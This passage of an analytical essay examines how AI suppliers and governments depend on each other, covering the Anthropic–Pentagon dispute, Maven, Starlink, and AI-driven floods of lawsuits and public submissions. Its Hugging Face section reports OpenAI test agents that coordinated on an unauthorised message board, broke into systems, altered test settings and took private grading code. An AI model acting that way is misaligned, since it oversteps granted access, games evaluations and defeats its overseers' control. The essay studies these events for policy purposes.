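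Most of what the two courts said about the technology is compatible, although they seem to disagree. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and that the two limits existed only as written terms. Katsas was concerned with the effects of earlier training, which can make a model refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Lin also had evidence about such refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

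The two laws also define the risk differently. The law before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law before Katsas covers manipulation by "any person". In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read even the broader law narrowly, arguing that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

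On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but may not cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government or from its private customers.

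### Who depended on whom

The department did rely on Anthropic. Michael told reporters in September that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time of the designation.

The department was able to replace Claude, but slowly. Its order of 5 March gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On that schedule, the switch took about seven months, part of it during a war, and slightly overran the deadline. Michael said that some users preferred the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster,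 though he was not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed restrictions on the government's platform, where users could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the replacement models.

Anthropic must have known how deeply embedded its product had become, but it did not appear to exploit that knowledge. It asked for no extra money and offered to ease the department's exit. It was not seeking a new concession either, since the two limits had been in force from the start. It refused to give them up and lost the customer. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order, so Hegseth was not bluffing when he talked of other vendors.

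Anthropic also depended on the department. It was worried about losing other customers, not about losing an agreement worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because contractors would drop Claude to protect their own government work. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about what dealing with it could mean for them. The department's main leverage was therefore its influence over other buyers, and Lin's ruling removed much of that leverage.

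The dispute is evidence that a state's dependence on a supplier does not always give the supplier political power. The department relied on one firm and found leaving expensive, but still got its way because it had substitutes and could threaten the firm's other business. A supplier with a stronger product might do better. On 7 April, five weeks after the ban, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei was at the White House discussing it, and around the same time news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. The court record does not establish that the agencies returned because no rival offered the same abilities, but if they did, Anthropic had regained some bargaining power within weeks.

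### Palantir and the Maven system

The department moved its work on Maven to other models months before it finished moving the rest of its work. Maven combines data from satellites, drones and other sources and helps commanders choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Google worked on an early version but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main supplier, and in 2025 the department raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to almost $1.3 billion.

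This makes Maven a second case in which an AI company objected to military work and the military replaced it. It also suggests that the military may have a more lasting dependence on Palantir, whose software holds the data connections, the screens that officers have learned to use and the links to other military systems. The language model is one component of that software, and engineers can exchange it for another. The quick change weakened Anthropic's bargaining position but may have strengthened Palantir's, since the department would have to replace all of those connections to leave Palantir. There is no public sign that Palantir has used this position to demand anything, though a supplier with a satisfied customer has little reason to do so.

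### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to keep its government and army online. SpaceX had sent terminals within days of the invasion. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and even the Pentagon could not change his mind, according to Bremmer's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*.

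Musk could refuse a state and keep his position, while Anthropic could not, for three reasons. First, Ukraine had no network comparable to Starlink. Second, it had no power over American companies, so it could not threaten one. Third, Starlink is a continuous service whose owner decides where it works, whereas the Pentagon had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not reach. The supplier of a live service can use its leverage during a battle, while a supplier of installed software gets leverage when the customer wants the next version.

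The US government has since tried to prevent the second possibility. In June 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. Constantin reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 requires vendors to get the government's approval before they disable, degrade or modify an AI model that the armed forces depend on.

### AI for a dollar

Civilian agencies bought AI on very different terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, announced agreements with four suppliers in August and September 2025. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year, and Google and xAI undercut them at 47 and 42 cents.

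The firms may have charged such low prices to raise the state's future switching costs. In the example above, a firm that gives its product away for one contract forgoes 35. If the state's staff come to rely on the product, so that leaving would cost 40, the firm can then charge 55 instead of 35. Over two further contracts, it earns an extra 40, which more than covers the 35 it gave up. The firms may also have wanted publicity, or favour with an administration that was about to decide how to regulate them.

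If suppliers set low chatbot prices to lock agencies in, this had not worked by February 2026. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform on the day of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Employees who use a chatbot to draft and summarise can switch to another in an afternoon, and GSA had signed up several suppliers. The longer time needed for classified systems, seven months, suggests that agencies depend less on the model than on the software, data and security approvals built around it. Low prices could still lead to lock-in later, once agencies let chatbots run whole procedures.

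### The dependency loop

In *Infrastructural Capture*, a paper from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, Späth and Molinero Junior (2025) describe a loop in which public agencies outsource a complex task to a technically superior firm and become dependent on it. This gives the firm political leverage, which it uses to influence the next round of outsourcing. They argue that earlier companies such as United Fruit and the oil majors were powerful, but that the US government never needed them to run its own offices. Technology firms now provide systems across every field of policy, supply much of what officials know about the world, and carry out public functions on their own platforms.

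The department depended on Anthropic for outsourced work, but that dependence did not win Anthropic the next round, which went to its competitors. Späth and Molinero Junior also go too far in claiming that oversight agencies cannot meaningfully audit such systems. The department and its cloud providers tested every new version of Claude before approving it, although testing a model's behaviour cannot rule out a hidden flaw.

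This account fits the AI industry as a whole better than it fits any one firm. The department responded to its dependence on one AI company by buying from several, which left it relying on private AI at least as much as before. Competition protects the department when the companies want different things, such as when one insists on limits that another will waive. It doesn't help when they all want the same thing, such as light regulation or protection from lawsuits, because every alternative supplier would ask for it too.

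### What limits a supplier's power

Having several vendors helps a government only if they are ready before a dispute begins. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, and a government that began vetting a replacement when a supplier refused its terms would have to wait just as long. Keeping a second supplier approved costs money even in years without a dispute, when the spending looks wasteful.

Another alternative is an *open-weight model*, one whose developer publishes the numerical parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computers. No supplier can withdraw copies already downloaded or change their terms. Suppose a ministry with no other alternative keeps such a model installed, and it is worth 50 and costs 20 to run. The ministry's outside option rises from zero to 30, so the price of the better commercial model falls from 60 to 45, even if the ministry never uses the open one.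 In late 2026 the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, which matters little for summarising documents but more for cyber defence. They are also Chinese, and an American or Taiwanese defence ministry would have good reason to distrust them. A state that relies on open models also depends on someone continuing to publish new ones.

A state's own technical staff make all its other alternatives more useful, because they can test rival models and move work to another supplier. If they reduced the switching cost in the example from 40 to 20, the price would fall from 55 to 45, so preparing to leave can pay for itself even if the state stays with its supplier. Staff alone would not let a government build a leading model. Segal puts US federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and US private investment in AI at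 more than $109 billion in 2024.

Governments can also compel firms to cooperate. The Defense Production Act lets a president require firms to put government orders first, but whether it could force a company to retrain a model that the company considers unsafe is legally unsettled. Hegseth threatened to use the Act this way but did not do so. Seizing a company is harder. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could grant that authority, and a seizure would then give the government the company's computers and current models. But the government could not force the researchers to stay, and a model loses much of its value within a year in a field where, as Michael put it, the leader may change every month.

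These powers belong mainly to the few countries that have leading AI companies. France, for example, cannot requisition an American laboratory. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, Constantin reports, developers in India lost access to them overnight. A country that buys AI from abroad therefore depends on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier. This gives European governments a reason to support companies such as France's Mistral, which has been building models for defence, even if its products are less capable. A dispute like Anthropic's would also be different under European law, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A laboratory that refused such a use would have to rely on its contract.

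### Rivals, instruments or partners

One of three broad views of these bargains treats technology firms as rivals of states. Its best-known version is the "technopolar" world that Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a risk consultancy, described in 2021, in which a few technology companies shape politics and sometimes steer it as states do. Starlink is his main example and a strong one, but its power depended on Ukraine being at war, with no substitute for the service and no leverage over the supplier. The Pentagon had both a substitute and leverage in its dispute with Anthropic, and there the state had the advantage.

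On another view, firms are instruments of states. Segal describes China as a place where companies and the state don't always want the same thing, but the Communist Party is in command and directs private effort towards its own goals. The June order to suspend two models shows that Washington can also use a company's products as a tool of foreign policy. However, this view doesn't account well for governments' lack of expertise. Segal observes that the people who know how to develop new models and understand their weaknesses mostly work in the laboratories. A government is therefore poorly placed to judge what to order a company to do, even when it has the power to give the order.

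Bremmer moved to a third view in 2025. He argued that the state and the technology industry were fusing, and that some of the industry's leaders had stopped trying to escape the state and were trying to take it over. His chief evidence was Musk, who spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign, received wide authority over the federal workforce and kept his companies. Bremmer feared a "hybrid Leviathan" in which public institutions serve a narrow elite. But Musk left the government in May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days, so that fusion was less stable than it looked. Musk's companies still kept their government business, and xAI's Grok was among the models that replaced Claude.

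In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and AI companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, and often do several of these things at once. A state may subsidise a company's research while threatening its supply of chips or electricity, and the company may improve public services while lobbying against oversight. This classification fits the Anthropic dispute well, since the company strengthened the armed forces, tried to restrict them, suffered for it, and then went back to helping other agencies with cybersecurity. However, it does not predict which effect will be strongest.

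The bargaining example predicts that a state will give way when it has no substitute for a firm and the firm has little to fear from it. The American government has rarely been in that position with an AI company so far, but Ukraine was with Starlink. The example also implies that suppliers will try to reduce what they have to fear. The Pentagon showed that officials could move a company's work to its competitors and endanger its private business within a week, which gives every AI supplier a reason to want friendly officials in those jobs.

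## How AI can raise the cost of governing

People outside government can use the same AI that ministries buy in ways that make the state's work more expensive. AI increases the *volume* of claims, lawsuits, complaints, records requests and public comments by making them easier to produce, while officials must still deal with each one. It increases *opacity* by helping people and firms hide or complicate what they do. It also brings *new harms*, such as automated cyberattacks and agents acting on their own, which governments did not previously have to police. There is a good deal of evidence on volume and little on opacity, while the evidence on new harms comes mainly from one large incident.

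### How a backlog grows

Suppose an agency can close 1,100 cases a week, receives 1,000, and has no backlog. If AI makes filing easier and new cases rise by 30 percent, the agency receives 1,300 a week and falls behind by 200. After a year, 10,400 cases are waiting, which is about nine and a half weeks of work. If the staff then become 20 percent faster, they can close 1,320 a week. The backlog then shrinks by only 20 cases a week, so clearing it would take ten years.

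AI can also make each case take longer. If every case takes 10 percent more time, the agency closes only 1,000 a week and must work 30 percent faster to keep up.

| | New cases a week | Cases closed a week | Change in backlog over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings up 30% | 1,300 | 1,100 | +10,400 |
| Filings up 30%, each case 10% longer | 1,300 | 1,000 | +15,600 |
| Filings up 30%, handling 20% faster | 1,300 | 1,320 | −1,040 |

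Software cannot speed up work that the law reserves for people. Let h be the share of handling time that a person must spend, and s the factor by which software speeds up the rest. Output then rises by the factor

G = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

G cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If people must do 90 percent of the work, the agency can gain at most 11 percent, which brings it to about 1,222 cases a week, still short of 1,300. If they must do 80 percent, the agency can gain 20 percent only if software does the remaining fifth six times as fast. If they must do more than about 85 percent, no software can stop the backlog from growing, and the agency has to hire people, turn cases away or get the law changed.

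US federal courts have limited capacity because only Congress can add judges, and it last expanded their number comprehensively in 1990 (Shah and Levy, 2026, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*). The judiciary's interim guidance also prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI.

Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan*, discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators in an interview with Forethought. The term comes from computer security, where an attacker uses many machines to send a website more requests than it can answer. A website can discard suspicious traffic, but a court usually has to read a complaint before rejecting it. Thousands of people using chatbots to file honest complaints would have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

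### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts provide the best measurements. Anyone may sue there without a lawyer, but few people used to, because it is hard to write a complaint that satisfies the rules. Shah and Levy found that from 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a party without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in fiscal 2025, up from an earlier average of 23,210, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed 2.8 million filings and found a similar rise. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 22.3 percent of cases in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

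The pattern fits the explanation that AI has made writing easier. The rise is large in civil rights cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and nearly absent in patent cases, which need experts and long preparation. The rise has also been gradual, like the spread of AI. Cohen-Sasson estimates that the plaintiffs' share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by 3 points a year afterwards.

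The complaints themselves also contain evidence of AI writing. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, some written by lawyers and some not. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Cohen-Sasson looked for sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots use unusually often, then adjusted for older complaints with the same features. By this measure, 13.9 percent of the freely written complaints since ChatGPT's release looked AI-written, compared with 4.3 percent of those on standard court forms.

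Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI explains the rise in filings. It points out that the increase began in 2021, that household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and that federal agencies have stopped bringing many of the cases they once brought on people's behalf. By October 2025, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions.

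Debt is not a convincing explanation. People who fall behind on their debts usually appear in court as defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that, among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, dropped from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. The retreat of federal agencies may well have added to the jump in 2025. But the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was already well above its old level in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change of administration.

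A rough calculation suggests that AI-written complaints make up only part of the increase in cases filed without lawyers. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed about 55 percent more cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, so about 35 percent of the later cases are additional. Cohen-Sasson's net figure for AI-written complaints of both kinds is 9.8 percent. Even if nobody would have filed any of these without AI, they would account for less than a third of the increase. AI's full effect could be larger, because this method misses people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote the complaint themselves. The sample also covers only two categories of case.

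Federal courts have kept up so far. Cases without lawyers end as quickly as they did before the pandemic, and by mid-2025 courts were closing over 4,000 of them a quarter within six months of filing, about twice as many as before. The courts could evidently speed up more than the agency in the example. But each case also creates more work. A case without lawyers now produces 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and hearings) in its first six months, up from 16.9. The number for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are probably using AI too. With more cases and more entries in each, the total number of entries per court from cases without lawyers was 158 percent above its earlier average. The records don't show whether judges worked longer or gave each case less attention.

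It is also unclear whether the new cases are worse. The complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. In Shah and Levy's data, the mix of outcomes hardly changed. Some litigants do well. Amr Abouelmagd, who wrote his filings with help from ChatGPT, won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in a custody dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026). Georgetown Law objects to treating such people as a burden. It is right that a claim is no less sound because the person making it could not afford a lawyer, but courts still have to spend time hearing it.

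### Tribunals, benefits and public comments

British employment tribunals look more like the agency in the example. Claims rose by 39 percent in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 percent to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The backlog has since reached a record 70,000, according to *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026). New claims were up 28 percent on the year before, but the tribunals also closed 6 percent fewer, and it is unclear whether AI-assisted claimants caused that drop.

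Employment judges have warned that AI is making claims more numerous and complex, although EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) notes that they describe the evidence on complexity as anecdotal. Among employers who see more disputes, one in three considers AI-written complaints a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*. Major changes to dismissal rights in January may soon increase disputes for reasons unrelated to AI. An employment law expert says in The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026) that AI could also be contributing to a rise in complaints in Ireland.

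The widest survey of public services strained by AI-assisted requests is *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, by Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan (2026). They searched twelve countries and included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in eleven countries qualified. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

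| Country | Service | What officials faced | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Records requests | A wave of AI-written requests | Considered bringing back fees |
| Japan | Comments on the national energy plan | More and longer comments | Blocked some internet addresses |
| United Kingdom | Comments on local planning | More and longer comments | Used AI to analyse them |
| Netherlands | Objections to property valuations | More and longer objections | Stopped agents collecting fees on some of them |
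| Brazil | Temporary disability benefit | Forged medical certificates | Improved its tools for detecting forgeries |
| South Korea | Civil lawsuits online | More complex filings | Set up a service to check case numbers |

Schmitz and colleagues found longer and more complex submissions in 90 percent of cases and a greater number of submissions in 60 percent, with half showing both. A remedy that limits how many requests one person may send would not prevent a 4,000-page request. In almost all cases, people used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it themselves. Agents that fill in and send the forms could increase the number of submissions much further.

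The survey cannot show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and some of those were rising before ChatGPT. An agency with a backlog also has a motive to blame AI rather than its own management. But the survey leaves out any surge that nobody has publicly connected with AI. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and think a collapse of services is unlikely.

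Some of the cost is money the state already owed. Not everyone who is entitled to a benefit applies for it, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps more eligible people apply, spending rises even if officials have no extra work. A government could respond by cutting the benefit or narrowing eligibility, but then people would lose support because others had learned to claim it.

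### Opacity

A government can regulate only what it can observe. Much of what officials do, from registering births to requiring company accounts, makes society easier to observe, or *legible*, as the political scientist James C. Scott put it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) predicts a "legibility arms race". Officials could use AI to analyse far more data than they can now, while people could use it to build intricate financial structures or create synthetic identities (records of people who don't exist). Society would also become harder to observe if billions of AI agents traded and corresponded for their users.

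Slower investigations can stop a rule from deterring offenders, even if the penalty stays the same. Suppose a factory saves 4 by dumping waste, the fine is 50, and inspectors catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is 5, so dumping does not pay. If AI-written paperwork doubles the time it takes to trace each load, the same inspectors catch one offender in twenty. The expected fine falls to 2.5, and dumping now pays. To restore the old deterrent, the government must double either the fine or the number of inspectors. When the offence is hiding income, the government also loses tax revenue.

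Evidence that this is happening is scarce, partly because successful concealment leaves no record. Brazil's forged medical certificates are one of the few clear examples. Software that detects AI-written text may help less than officials hope. Georgetown Law cites a study in which a detector's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 4.6 percent on paraphrased text.

Earlier digital technology made some activity easier for states to monitor and some harder. Bullock and colleagues note that electronic payments helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies opened new ways to launder money. AI can also make behaviour easier to monitor. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this without consequences, but regulators could see every rolling stop once software was doing the driving. Opacity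 is therefore likely to grow most where the state cannot demand records, for instance because the money or the company is abroad.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board. The roughly 700 that joined the attack seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

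On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). An ordinary hacking case depends on who did it and whether they meant to. Here no person chose the target and an AI system cannot be a defendant, so the state has to prove what the company should have expected from its agents and what a careful developer would have done to stop them. Courts have little precedent for either question, and much of the evidence is probably on OpenAI's computers.

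The attack burdens government in a different way from a backlog. Four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and a private organisation carried out the first independent investigation. To respond faster, a state would need investigators who can read the records of hundreds of agents, and a legal right to see those records before it sues. Bullock and colleagues add that an AI system cannot be punished as a person can, so deterrence has to target the people who build and run it. That is feasible when the developer is a large company in California, but it would be much harder if the agents ran on stolen computers or came from a model that anyone could download.

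A single attack is weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen, and this one hit a company, not a public service. But the developer had not intended it, and law enforcement agencies cannot plan for unintended attacks by watching known criminals.

### Whether governments could still restrain AI

A government might decide that some AI is too dangerous to police after the fact, and that it must stop companies from building it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this option may disappear. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extreme risks from AI. His argument runs as follows:

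1. Governments may one day conclude that further AI development is unacceptably dangerous, so they should keep the ability to restrain it, even if they see no need to do so now.
2. The practical way to restrain it is to ban training runs above a certain amount of computing. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, whereas running the finished model takes only a few.
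3. Such a ban works only if governments can find and monitor the chips, if models below the limit remain safe, if nobody has already built a dangerous model, and if the major powers are willing to enforce the ban and let others check on them.
4. Current trends are weakening each of these conditions, and some of the changes are almost impossible to reverse.
5. Nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should act early.

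Improvements in training methods are the clearest example of the fourth step. According to the estimates Barnett cites, they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 120 chips after four years at the slow end of that range, or three chips after two years at the fast end. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of machines, at ever greater cost, until they could no longer do it. Deleting a dangerous model after it has been trained wouldn't solve the problem either, because the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and there is no known way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

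Barnett sorts fifteen such developments by how hard they are to reverse. He rates better training methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to undo, and the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on AI as "difficult". He puts the influence of AI companies in the easiest class, "reversible", along with other states' refusal to accept inspections. He expects the companies to grow richer and more powerful, to lobby against restraint, and perhaps to use their own AI to win over the public.

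Barnett does not explain that classification at length, but it is plausible for a single company. Voters can elect less friendly politicians, and the Pentagon showed how quickly a government can turn against a supplier. It is less plausible for the industry as a whole if government agencies cannot do without its products. Temporary influence can also have permanent effects. A company that delays limits on training for three years may later lose all its support in government, but the training methods that people discovered in those years will remain. Barnett's scheme allows for this, because it lists company influence as something that worsens both public dependence on AI and states' reluctance to accept inspections.

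The argument is more convincing on its technical steps than on the political will the scheme requires. Barnett's ban needs the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, and he concedes that leaders would be unlikely to accept this today. He also notes that governments that accept less safety, such as those relying mainly on lawsuits against AI companies, have less need to monitor chips. But the precautions he recommends cost relatively little. Governments could record where chips are, encourage small users to rent computing instead of buying it, and require developers to report what their models can do. These steps would also help a government investigate another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

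### Whether the state can use the same tools

The main objection to this argument is that officials can use AI too, and some already do. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools. EconoTimes reports that a British government department has saved money with a tool called Consult. Public administration also suits AI fairly well, because agencies write down most of their rules.

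The state keeps pace most easily where software can check a submission with as little effort as other software needs to produce it. A form with fixed fields that draws on records the government already holds is easy to check, whether a person or an AI agent filled it in. Samuel Hammond's model is Estonia, whose government he describes as an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. Delhi's automatic block on tax credits worked for a similar reason, because it did not wait for an inspector. Free text is much harder to deal with, and most of the overloaded services accept it. Reliable digital identities would also let an agency limit how many requests each person sends, though not how long they are.

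Agencies can also be slower than the public to adopt AI. People can use a new chatbot on the day it appears, whereas an agency may have to find the money, run a tender, check the system's security and retrain its staff. One such step, Anthropic's clearance for classified work, took 18 months. In the example, an agency that took two years to become 20 percent faster would have 20,800 cases waiting by then and would need another twenty years to clear them. A smaller improvement in the first month would have helped more. Buying the software is also not enough if nobody has the authority to act on what it finds, as happened when a model identified fake firms in India.

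The law often changes even more slowly. Many countries restrict automated decisions with good reason, since a person who loses a benefit should be able to find out why and challenge the decision. Existing powers can also be poorly suited to the problem. British authorities may refuse a records request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer, but Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that legislators did not design these powers for machine-written requests. Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to determine which responses are lawful before a surge arrives.

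Governments that need to respond quickly to a surge in AI-assisted requests are likely to make services harder to use. They can introduce a fee or require an in-person appointment in little time, and such measures have worked in earlier surges. But these measures also keep out poor people and those who struggle with forms, who may have gained the most from AI's help. They don't always work, either. American federal courts charge $405 to file a case, yet filings by people without lawyers rose steeply.

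The prospects differ for the other two mechanisms, concealment and cyberattacks. In countering concealment, the state has an advantage over private users of AI because it can order people to keep records and hand them over. A few companies own the most capable tools for defending against cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Governments that use AI to handle the extra work AI creates will often buy it from the firms whose products created that work. OpenAI, for example, supplies ChatGPT both to people who use it to write complaints and to federal agencies.

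## Whom the state depends on when AI supplies its revenue and its staff

Governments that use AI to handle their caseload need fewer officials. If private firms also replace workers with AI, governments collect less tax on wages and have to rely more on taxing profits and spending. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these changes would make governments less responsive to their citizens. Its argument runs as follows:

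1. Governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, to work as officials and soldiers, and to obey most laws voluntarily.
2. AI can reduce each of these needs by producing taxable income, doing the work of officials and soldiers, and making rules easier to enforce.
3. Governments will adopt AI for these purposes because it is cheaper than human staff and because rival states will adopt it.
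4. Elections and courts will survive, but a government will lose less by ignoring the people who use them.
5. The pressure on governments to serve their citizens will therefore weaken.

If most public revenue comes from a few AI companies, the government has to take their threats to leave the country or slow their investment more seriously. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects income tax revenue to fall sharply just as more people need welfare. The government would then have to "strike a deal" with the AI industry to tax companies and capital instead, and the industry would gain a say in public spending.

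### Need and the power to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites South Korea and Taiwan as evidence for its first premise. Their authoritarian governments invested in schooling and the rule of law to compete economically, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

But rulers have also depended on people without serving their interests. Imperial Russia conscripted serfs for terms of up to 25 years and gave them no vote. Governments had mixed motives for providing public schooling, one of the paper's main examples. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom the paper cites, found that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience.

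People gain influence from a government's dependence on them only if they can withhold what it needs. Serfs could not leave their villages, whereas workers with a union and a choice of employers can strike or quit. AI could therefore weaken citizens by making their work less valuable, and by making refusal easier to detect and punish even where the government still needs them.

### Labour's share of income

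Taxes on wages fund a large part of the public budget in rich countries. The US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings, supplied about 35 percent, and individual income tax supplied nearly half, though some of that falls on investments and business income. Income tax and National Insurance bring in a little over 40 percent of British public revenue. In Germany, income tax and social contributions make up nearly two-thirds of tax revenue.

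The *labour share* is the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming it was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, which fell to 49.6 percent. On that measure, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

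The labor share began falling long before chatbots. According to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Federal Reserve, it stayed near 63 percent through the late twentieth century, began falling in the early 2000s and dropped sharply in the global financial crisis. S&P Global (2026) puts the average at 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. He added that the share could fall below 50 percent if the gains keep going to capital and to a limited number of firms.

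Part of the recent fall in labour's share of income may also come from how statisticians measure it. The income that does not go to workers includes depreciation, the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, and some taxes. Higher tariffs therefore lower labour's measured share, even though customs duties are not profit. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, finds that labour's share is within its historical range once depreciation and taxes are left out. The economist Joel Prakken finds no decline since ChatGPT's release "when correctly measured", though he acknowledges that AI's effects may be hidden in particular industries or come later.

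The figures therefore do not show that AI has begun to erode the tax base. Wages also continued to grow in the year to the third quarter, as hourly pay rose 0.7 percent faster than prices and total hours worked rose slightly.

### How far the labour share would have to fall

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing work. If capital receives a share α of output, labour receives 1 − α. A higher tax rate takes more of each wage, but people also work less, by an amount that depends on the elasticity ε. In their model, the rate that raises the most revenue is

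τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

and the revenue it raises, as a share of output, is

R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With an elasticity of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the results are:

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

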